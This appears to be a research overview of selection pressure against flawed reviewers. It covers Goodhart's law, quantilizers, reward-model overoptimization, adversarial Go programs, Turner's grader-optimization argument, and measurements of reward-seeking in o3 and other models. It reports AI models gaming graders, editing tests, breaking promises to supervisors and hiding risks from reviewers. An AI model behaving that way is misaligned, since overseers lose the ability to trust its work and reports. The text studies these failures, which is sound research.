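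A threat model for the planner would state how many drafts it can compare, how well it can predict the reviewer, whether it learns from rejections, and whether it has any goal besides approval. Much of the dispute about AI safety is over what to assume on these points. The weak claim in the Arbital discussion assumes only that the planner is very good at winning approval, while the strong claim adds a hidden goal. Yudkowsky puts almost no limit on what a superintelligence could do, and no defence can protect against an attacker whose abilities have no limit.

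### The demand for a working demonstration

*POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a forum post by lc, describes a blunter way that hackers deal with exaggerated threats. POC stands for "proof of concept", and GTFO is a crude way to tell people without one to leave. Someone who argues that a flaw exists gets no credit, however convincing the argument, until somebody has made the attack work, ideally on a real product but at least on a toy program.

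According to lc, the field needs this rule because predicting trouble is too easy. People remember the warnings that come true and forget the others. Researchers also earn more when threats look serious. Beginners keep inventing attacks that almost work because they underestimate how carefully the defenders have thought. They start "seeing ghosts", like nervous chess players who imagine threats that aren't on the board.

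lc illustrates the rule with an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a real network program that a worm exploited in 1988. A partygoer warns its programmer that the language C lets an overlong message spill into parts of memory where it doesn't belong. They guess that an attacker would overwrite the program's own instructions, so the programmer makes those read-only. They have guarded against an attack that wouldn't have worked anyway, and most of the internet later goes down. In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on one and discovers that the danger is different and worse. A message of 868 bytes, sent to a password field with room for 64, can overwrite the address that determines which instructions the computer runs next. The two can now discuss a defence against something real.

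In 2023, one optimist used this rule against warnings about AI, saying that researchers had demonstrated almost none of the predicted failures except reward hacking and learning slightly wrong goals, and those only in toy systems. An opponent replied that researchers could still fool programs that read handwritten digits, and that simple tricks could beat Go programs stronger than any human player. The optimist answered that neither example involved an AI with the wrong goals. The two couldn't agree on what a demonstration would have to show, which fits Pope's complaint that alignment has no clear sign of what counts as "broken".

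lc suggested some standards. The best demonstration would be a product already on sale that works against the wishes of the company that made it. Next would come a failure that researchers produce with ordinary training tools, and then one that they produce under artificial conditions meant to imitate more capable systems. A reader objected that only the staff of a few AI companies had the models and computers for such work. lc replied that researchers could start with public models, just as the partygoer had started with a sample program. Another reader later asked where to place Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. That work shows that such a model can exist, but says much less about whether ordinary training would produce one.

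### Failures that come too late to learn from

A reader of MIRI's second dialogue offered the payment company PayPal as a counterexample to Coral's claim that nobody can add security later. The reader wrote that PayPal's founders had no idea at first that fraud would be a problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it became so good at fighting fraud. This is good evidence against a universal rule, but PayPal could learn from fraud because it could measure and survive the loss from each theft.

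Some failures can't be fully demonstrated without causing them. A complete demonstration that a planner would seize power if it could get away with it would require the planner to seize power. In the debate with the optimist, an opponent suggested that people might not take the danger seriously until an AI had shown that it could kill tens of millions. Another participant answered that researchers need demonstrations not only to persuade people but also to find out whether they are working on the real problem.

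The company can safely test whether the search finds flaws in the reviewer by having experts check the approved plans without carrying any of them out. This wouldn't show what a planner with a hidden goal would do once it had a real opportunity, because such a planner might recognize the test. It is therefore reasonable to demand proof of the weak claim, but proof of the strong claim may be impossible to get before it is too late. This doesn't make the strong claim any more likely to be true, and its supporters still need indirect evidence for it.

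The other reply is that a designer who removes an assumption needs no estimate of the attacker. lc's story supports this reply as much as it supports demonstrating attacks. After the partygoer's eight weeks of work, the programmer blocks the attack he has seen, and a cleverer one still brings down the internet. lc blames both characters for lacking the security mindset, because they could have changed the language or the compiler so that messages could never spill over. That would have stopped both attacks, including the one nobody had demonstrated.

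The strength of this reply depends on how much the company loses by taking a precaution. It loses little by keeping approved marketing campaigns away from the controls of a power station, and it can do that without knowing how cunning its planner is. It could also forbid any plan that the reviewer doesn't fully understand, again without assessing the planner. But that would rule out many of the plans that made a very capable planner worth having, and the company would have to weigh that loss against the danger, which requires some idea of how likely the danger is.

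## Whether selection alone turns rare flaws into common ones

When a planner writes n drafts and submits the one with the best score, the danger depends on how many drafts it compares, how rare flawed drafts are, and how well the flawed ones score. Suppose that a fraction p of drafts is flawed, that the drafts are independent of one another, and that every flawed draft outscores every sound one. The planner then submits a flawed plan whenever it has written at least one. All n drafts are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the submitted plan is flawed with probability

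1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one draft in a million is flawed, the chance that at least one of a planner's drafts is flawed is about 0.1% for a thousand drafts, 63% for a million and nearly 100% for ten million. But if flaws are unrelated to the score used to choose the plan, the chance that the submitted plan is flawed stays at one in a million, however many drafts the planner compares.

Many flaws probably fall between these cases. The middle column of the table covers the case where scores follow a bell curve and flawed drafts score, on average, one standard deviation higher than sound ones.

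| Drafts compared | Flawed drafts always score highest | Flawed drafts score somewhat higher | Flaws unrelated to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.008% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.012% | 0.0001% |

In the middle case, choosing the best of a million drafts makes a flaw about 80 times as common, but still only one submitted plan in 12,000 is flawed. The planner would have to compare roughly 10⁴⁶ drafts before its choice was more likely to be flawed than sound. Selection makes a rare flaw common only if flawed plans tend to score much higher than sound ones.

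Ties also limit the damage. Suppose the reviewer rates plans from 1 to 10 and would give a 10 to one in 100 sound drafts and to every flawed one. If a planner writes many drafts and picks at random among the 10s, its chance of picking a flawed plan is about one in 10,000, and writing more drafts doesn't raise it. But there will be few ties if the planner predicts the reviewer's enthusiasm to several decimal places.

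The formula assumes that the planner writes each draft without learning from earlier ones, and a search like that would never have found the bad inputs in MIRI's kilobyte example. A planner can also revise a promising draft and keep each change that raises the score, much as an attacker can find a password one letter at a time. If the score rises gradually on the way to a flaw, this search can reach the flaw in far fewer than 1/p steps.

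### Two reviewers who each miss one plan in a thousand

Two independent reviewers who each miss one flawed plan in 1,000 will both miss an ordinary flawed plan about once in a million times. But if the planner can predict both reviewers accurately and submits only plans that both will approve, they will approve every flawed plan they receive. About one in a million of the planner's flawed drafts would still pass both reviewers, but those are the only flawed drafts it submits.

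Adding reviewers makes the planner search longer. With one reviewer, the planner needs about 700 flawed drafts for an even chance that at least one gets through. With two it needs about 700,000, and with three about 700 million. That may be enough protection if each draft takes a lot of resources to write.

Most of this gain disappears if the planner can work on the reviewers separately. Suppose one wording in a thousand hides a flaw from the first reviewer, and one choice of chart in a thousand hides it from the second. A planner that tries both at random needs about a million attempts. A planner that can predict each reviewer's verdict can find the wording in about 1,000 attempts, keep it, and find the chart in about 1,000 more. A reliability test on ordinary plans would give a miss rate of one in a million in either case.

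### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Whether flawed plans score well depends on why the reviewer's score differs from a plan's real value. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways optimization can break the statistical link between a goal and its proxy.

The regressional variant requires only random noise. If a plan's score equals its value plus some noise, a plan with a very high score probably has a high value and positive noise, so its value is usually lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because it occurs with any inexact score.

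In the extremal variant, selection favors cases so extreme that the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. A reviewer who has learned that detailed plans tend to be careful may misjudge a plan so detailed that nobody can check it.

The causal variant arises when acting on the world changes the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for. Engineers who build many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow that wind. A teacher who alters students' grades raises them without teaching anyone, and a planner able to edit the reviewer's recorded ratings could similarly raise them without producing better plans.

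In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goals, and in one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models it arranges for errors in the score to coincide with what it wants. Suppose a planner secretly wants computing power. It could write some drafts that give it more computing power and that the reviewer will overrate, and others that give it less and that the reviewer will underrate. The drafts don't favour the planner on average, so an inspector who looked only at the average would find nothing wrong. But the reviewer approves the drafts with the highest scores, and those do favour the planner.

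Only the adversarial variant requires someone with hostile aims, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the optimization matters more than the adversary. But the four variants do very different amounts of harm. Ordinary noise makes the chosen plan turn out worse than expected, but usually still better than a plan picked at random.

### How much of a high score is real

For the simplest kind of noise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an exact answer. Suppose a plan's score is its value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves (normal distributions). If a plan scores s points above average, its value is expected to be above average by

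s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, half of the extra score is real value. With standard deviations of 1, the best of a thousand drafts scores about 4.6 above average and is worth about 2.3. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The gap between score and value grows, but more selection still produces better plans.

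This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. On a bell curve, they become rare so fast that a score of 20 most often comes from a value near 10 and an error near 10. Some distributions, such as those of financial returns, are heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an extreme result falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. About one draft in 8,000 has an error above 20, whereas about one in 10²³ has a value above 10. Almost every draft that scores above 20 is therefore an ordinary plan with a very large error.

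Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that extreme selection can then gain nothing. As the score required of a plan rises without limit, the average value of the plans that reach it approaches the average value of all plans. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Value and error are independent.
2. The average value is finite.
3. The errors are heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense than usual, so that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large number about twice as often as a single error does.
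4. Value has a much lighter tail than error. For some k greater than 1, the chance of a value above t, multiplied by tᵏ, becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t as t grows.

If large errors instead become rare faster than any exponential curve, and value has a finite average but no upper limit, the average value of the selected plans grows without limit, as it does with bell curves.

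Despite the title of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, selection that gains nothing can waste a company's computing power without making its plans more harmful. The winner is an ordinary draft that the reviewer has hugely overrated. If one ordinary draft in a million is dangerous, and the size of the reviewer's error is unrelated to danger, then about one winner in a million is dangerous too.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail in practice, and without it even light-tailed errors can spoil the selection. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rates very good and very bad plans perfectly. Plans within one standard deviation of the average, however, get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of value, so the reviewer isn't biased. Yet a mediocre plan with an error of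 8 is far more common than a plan with a value of 8, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre plans. However strong the selection becomes, the average value of the winners approaches only 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. But among the mediocre plans, those with values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score, so they come to dominate.)

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, programs that learn from people's choices to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers often use such a program as a cheap substitute for a human reviewer. One of them rated 16,000 answers written by a language model, and its ratings roughly followed a bell curve. Its ratings of 30,000 random strings of text were harder to interpret. A search for strings with extreme ratings found only modest ratings. These results suggest light tails, but no search can cover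 all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

Capping the score is one way to avoid heavy-tailed errors, because a reviewer who can't give more than 10 out of 10 can't make an unlimited error. But the cap can distort the goal. If a stock-trading program's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the program has no incentive to increase profits or limit losses past those points.

### Choosing at random from the top

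Another way to limit selection is to stop short of the best plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, a system that Jessica Taylor proposed while she was a researcher there. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those experienced human planners would write, weighted by how often they would write them. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, using the same weights.

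The quantilizer's guarantee has a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, and let H(a) be its hidden harm, which can't be negative. The quantilizer chooses from a set of plans with a total probability of q, so it picks plan a with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is the sum of each plan's harm times the probability of picking it, which is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a) × H(a). That last sum is the expected harm of a plan drawn directly from the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm on average, even if nobody knows what the hidden harms are.

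With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the human planners'. If their plans do an average of $50 of hidden damage, the quantilizer's do at most $5,000. If one in a million of their plans would be disastrous, the quantilizer picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times, even if all the disastrous plans get top scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of a million such plans could raise that chance to 63%. The reviewer whose top ratings tied had the same one-in-10,000 chance of picking a disastrous draft because picking at random among the top 1% of drafts is quantilizing.

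The company could get a similar guarantee by taking the best of 100 human plans, since a disastrous plan would then have only 100 chances to appear. The quantilizer's choice scores slightly higher, ranking on average above 99.5% of human plans, compared with 99.0% for the best of 100. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how much more likely any plan becomes.

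The guarantee depends on how rarely the trusted distribution produces disastrous plans. If one human plan in 1,000 were disastrous, the bound for q = 0.01 would be a 10% chance of disaster. The risk also accumulates with repeated use. If the quantilizer's chance of disaster were one in 10,000 per plan, a company that carried out 10,000 of its plans would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster, whereas the human planners would have had a 1% chance. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The quantilizer also can't choose a plan that no human planner would write, though such plans may be the main reason to want a very capable AI.

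Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed why a quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits, which count as negative costs. If a few human plans have enormous hidden benefits, these can cancel out the enormous hidden harms of others, so the human average looks fine. The quantilizer might then pick the harmful plans and leave out the beneficial ones. When benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the human planners comes with any guarantee.

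Carey also tried quantilizers in three computer games, each with a misleading score. In a pinball game, for example, a player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which counted as cheating. Programs that maximized the score exploited its flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players. It used q = 0.01 in a game where a one-legged robot had to hop forward. In pinball, the only game that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

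### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how selection affects the real quality of language models' answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then picked answers that a small model rated highly and checked how the large model rated them.

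As the selection became stronger, the large model's ratings first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the answers away from what the language model would otherwise write. For the best of n answers, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's rating follows

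d × (α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The rating peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent bell-curve noise can't explain this fall, since it would let real quality keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the extremal variant. For instance, if longer answers are usually better, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and keep doing so even when they are too long. Kwa and colleagues, who had found no sign of heavy tails in most of their tests, thought errors and real quality were probably dependent.

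Reward models that were larger or trained on more data held up better against selection. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. Its answers started out better, but their real quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable system automatically exploits a flawed check more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and that the pattern might not last once models could.

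*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. One of Gao's formulas fitted these methods surprisingly well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest real quality the smaller models could reach this way grew extremely slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of training choices. For the smallest model, a plain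 logarithm fitted almost equally well.

Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit from a mathematical model in which the real quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain from selection can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2rM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of choices in the training data, and r is the share of the possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If all of them are relevant, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ, or by 37% for 500 times as much data.

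They advise letting K grow in line with ln(rM). For the best of n answers, K is close to ln n − 1, so n should grow roughly in proportion to M. In this model, a planner that compares ten times as many drafts needs a reviewer who has learned from about ten times as many examples. Otherwise the extra drafts bring little benefit and may make the result worse.

A worse answer from a chatbot is far from a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) investigates when optimizing a flawed score leads to one. For an AI with a fixed score that depends only on outcomes, it establishes conditions under which maximizing the score tends to end in catastrophe if the AI is capable enough. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal, for example, might rearrange the world. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, like that of an untrained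 robot that falls over and lies there. Preventing catastrophe through a better score would require designers to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it made random changes, its human colleagues would seldom accept one, so it could do little harm. Marklund and colleagues also showed that limiting the AI's ability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as real quality peaked at a moderate level of selection in Gao's experiments.

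Much depends on what outcomes the AI can bring about. In the situations Marklund and colleagues consider, the vast majority of outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present, so an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal hard enough will probably bring about one of them. This is plausible for a superintelligence that can rearrange the world, but much less so for a planner that can only choose among marketing campaigns, most of which would leave the world about as it is.

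### Superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go show how rare flaws can survive in a system that performs very well in ordinary use. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries could make only legal moves, but during training they could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict its move in any position.

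The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented early passing and ran the search again. The new adversary exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary surrounded and captured. Yudkowsky predicts this pattern when a designer blocks one attack and leaves the search running.

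Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without lookahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough for superhuman play. The original KataGo still lost 72% of its games when it examined ten million positions per move. The adversaries had learned very little except how to exploit KataGo, and they lost to human amateurs. Human experts could copy the ring strategy and beat several superhuman programs with it.

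KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings, which stopped the original attack. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR AI, reports that a newly trained adversary still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it examined 65,536.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood adversaries trained specifically against it. One adversary used an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it did less well than the ring attacks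 when KataGo examined more.

KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to avoid these mistakes, even though Go is a contest and KataGo was trained to win. A search aimed at KataGo found them quickly. This is strong evidence that a system with a good average record can still have flaws that a directed search will find. However, Wang and colleagues built the adversaries to look for KataGo's mistakes, and a company might build its planner for another purpose.

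## Whether a planner looks for flaws in its reviewer depends on the design

The programs that beat KataGo were built only to beat it. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that many proposals for safe AI create the same kind of opponent by accident. They pair a planner with a grader, meaning a reviewer or any other rule for scoring plans, and then give the planner the goal of getting high grades. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that holds up against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. But he attributes the problem to the design, arguing that a planner with a different aim would have no reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

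### Wanting a good plan and wanting a high grade

Turner's main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and behave well. Suppose she could make him want either to work hard and behave well, or to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first she would see no difference. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realizing it she gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the gym. A boy who wants high ratings gradually learns this and does less homework. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that chalking strange marks on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes his mental model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy who wants to work hard has no reason to draw the marks, because drawing them isn't hard work.

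The ratings-seeking boy searches his own prediction of his mother's judgment, just as the planner in the simplest design searches its prediction of the reviewer's, so he never has to tamper with her actual opinion. Keeping the reviewer in a locked room therefore wouldn't help. Turner adds that simple goals don't help either, because the trouble comes from aiming at the grade. If a superintelligent planner can search a wide range of real-world plans, he argues, it will find ways to fool even a grader that only has to judge whether someone moved a strawberry.

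Turner does not object to evaluating plans. He might think of five things to do with his brother today and choose the one that sounds the most fun. He uses a rating to choose, but he wants a fun day. A man whose only goal was to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun would be very different. If both were offered a plan that tricks people into expecting fun that never arrives, Turner would turn it down once he understood it. The other man would gladly accept it, because it has the high rating he was looking for.

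A planner with the better aim can still make mistakes. One reader imagined the hard-working boy reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would help him concentrate, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but claimed that the boy isn't looking for such errors and would want to avoid them. Pope similarly expects an AI with good values to avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

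### Three ways to build the planner

A company chooses how to train and use its planner, but it can't directly choose the planner's goals. During either training or use, the company may select for plans that fool the reviewer.

Suppose the company trains the planner on the reviewer's approval. If some drafts win approval by burying a risk in an appendix, the planner learns to bury risks, even if it never thinks about the reviewer. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which a model grades its own answers from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward. An answer that deserves 0.7 earns 1 if the model grades it 1, so training favours inflated grades however bad the answer is. The experiments found the predicted inflation. If the company also has the planner predict the reviewer's ratings and submit the draft with the highest, it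 favours drafts that exploit the reviewer's flaws again each time it uses the planner. Turner warns about this last design.

The company could instead wait a year and reward the planner for what its plans achieved, such as higher sales or fewer power cuts. A plan that fooled the reviewer and then visibly failed would count against the planner. But the reviewer still decides which plans are carried out. Suppose a plan would earn 10 points if carried out and nothing if rejected. If the reviewer approves the plan half the time when it describes its risks honestly and 90% of the time when it leaves them out, honesty earns an average of 5 points and concealment earns 9. Training on outcomes would therefore teach the planner to mislead the reviewer about plans that score well. This does serious damage when the points leave out something important, for example when a campaign raises sales for a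 year by deceiving customers, who then sue the following year.

A planner trained on later outcomes may also learn to use the early steps of a plan to influence how people measure the results. *MONA* (2025) proposes to prevent this by rewarding each step as the AI takes it, based partly on an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later results never affect the reward for earlier steps, so the AI should learn only the kinds of foresight that make sense to the overseer. The method reduces multi-step reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) but increases reward hacking within single steps, which *MONA* considers easier to deal with. The company would again rely on human judgment, since a step that only looked useful could be rewarded as much as one that was useful.

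A third possibility is to train the planner to imitate plans that good human planners have written. *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* asks why anyone would build a generator of all possible plans when they could build one that produces plans similar to past ones. An imitator gets no reward for fooling the reviewer, though choosing which plans it copies introduces some selection. If the reviewer approved 40% of the submitted plans and the imitator copies only those, any given kind of plan can be at most 2.5 times as common among the copied plans as among the submitted ones, which is a mild distortion. But suppose the imitator writes a new batch, the company trains the next imitator on the 40% that the reviewer approves, and the process repeats. Even if each imitator copies its examples perfectly, the limit rises to about 98 times after five rounds and about 9,500 times after ten.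 The company would by then have a planner trained on approval, although no single round involved much selection.

People can also recreate the search by selecting from the imitator's drafts. If an employee asks for a thousand drafts and forwards the one that the reviewer will probably like best, a rare flaw that appeals to the reviewer will be more common among forwarded drafts than among all the drafts. This happens even though the imitator isn't optimizing for high ratings and the employee may only want to save the reviewer time. Turner's argument is about the planner's motives, so it doesn't cover this case.

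(Removing dangerous plans from the examples may not remove the knowledge of how to make them. *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* points out that the deletions may leave a gap with a recognizable shape, from which a very good learner could work out what was missing. That would teach the imitator a trick without giving it a reason to use it.)

### Imperfect values and strong searches

Rohin Shah, who had argued elsewhere for very low failure rates, accepted that a planner that wants high grades will try to trick the grader. But he asked how the alternative avoids the same risk. The mother might instil a slightly wrong aim, so that her son values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in ever harder courses, and sees his grades fall. Someone training an AI to make diamonds might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for it, and end up with an AI that wants to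 produce pictures. Shah's view is that people always have to refine the target while a strong optimizer finds its errors, whether that target is a reviewer's rating or a value inside the AI.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. If one diamond fanatic prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white, both will make diamonds however intelligent they become, whereas an AI that wants high diamond *ratings* will not. He thinks of a value as many small influences on decisions. A person's love of candy might consist of thousands of habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, and the person would still love candy after losing a few. Shah replied that he was worried about an AI acquiring a wrong habit, such as favouring plans that produce pictures, and not about it losing a right one. Both have a point, since some errors in a value are harmless and others are disastrous,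 but their examples can't show which kind training usually produces. Turner also says that a very capable AI with bad values would kill people.

Shah also described how a strong search can exploit errors without aiming at them. In his example, an AI that truly wants diamonds runs so many factories that saving even 0.001% of their costs is worth a great deal. It thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the product, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as a diamond. The harder it looks for savings, the more it runs into cases where its concept of a diamond is vague. Turner replied that this AI wants to avoid errors, while a grade-seeker looks for errors that raise its grade. That difference matters a lot for errors the AI can recognize, but much less for those it doesn't regard as errors. Another reader pointed out that the AI may consider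 something a clever idea even though its programmers would call it a flaw.

A reader objected that people join cults and adopt crazy ideologies without wanting to fool themselves, and that an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come up with at least as many dangerous ideas. Turner answered that in most such cases somebody else has shaped the idea to win converts. The reader thought that many of these beliefs come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and added that charitable funders face applicants who will write whatever wins a grant. Funders respond by checking proposals more carefully, and nobody calls their work hopeless. Turner agreed that funders have to do this, since such applicants exist, but said that anyone designing a charitable system from scratch would be wise not to create such applicants. This is a good reply if the company can control whether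 its training produces an AI that behaves like them.

Shah thought the company would need a good reviewer in any case. A plan might consist of a DNA sequence and an instruction to release the resulting organism into a pond. The planner knows what the organism does, but a reviewer who sees only the finished plan may not. A planner that judged its own plans would at least use that knowledge. Shah replied that the reviewer could see the planner's reasoning too. He added that the same problem arises during training, when a reviewer who can't tell what a plan does may reward a bad one and instil the wrong value. Turner's design has one large advantage here, which is that the reviewer has to judge correctly only the plans that come up while the planner is being trained. If the finished planner wants high ratings, the reviewer must not be fooled by any plan the planner ever thinks of, including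 those it thinks of after becoming much more intelligent.

Turner's conclusion closely resembles Yudkowsky's rule against running a search that will hurt you if it succeeds, which Turner quotes with approval. Turner proposes instead building a planner that searches for good outcomes because it cares about them. He has sketched a way to do this by giving an already trained model further rewards, for instance whenever it collects a diamond. But Yudkowsky expects training to instil the wrong goal by default. They therefore still disagree mostly about training, specifically how accurate the rewards have to be to instil roughly the right aim, and how hard a planner with that aim can search before its remaining errors become dangerous.

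### Whether training on a score makes models want the score

Turner had already argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards doesn't, by definition, produce an AI that wants rewards. The reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and what the AI comes to want is a separate question. He called an AI a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task were eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. He thought training was unlikely to produce such an AI, partly because a system at the start of training knows nothing about rewards and so can't pursue them.

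He later withdrew that last argument, since language models have read about rewards before anyone rewards them. But in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* he maintained that models that cheat on tests are finding unintended ways to do the task, which isn't the same as wanting the reward. One commenter there accepted the distinction but doubted that it offers much comfort. They thought that in some coding work OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task", in a sense of "solve" that includes tampering with the tests. If that tendency grew, it could become dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward.

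A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend are hard to tell apart, because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. For instance, one copy's documents implied that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, while the other copy's implied the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method usually identified the right party,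 although on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four snapshots of o3 that OpenAI had saved while training the model's abilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the job only by using it. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded finished work and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

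These results are strong evidence that training on a score can make a model care more about what the scorer wants. The broken promises don't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the model that broke its promise also completed the task. The coding-style tests come closer to his parable, since the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the program works and can only please someone. But the method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence that a model's concern for the grader grows over time also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short coding tasks.

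Scoring results instead of opinions doesn't prevent this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded them when their code passed automatic tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the models' beliefs about the grader shifted one coding habit. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points before the model learned to cheat and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose less, from 2 points to 15. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. Such training may also favour motives other than wanting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least roughly as plausible and carry different risks.

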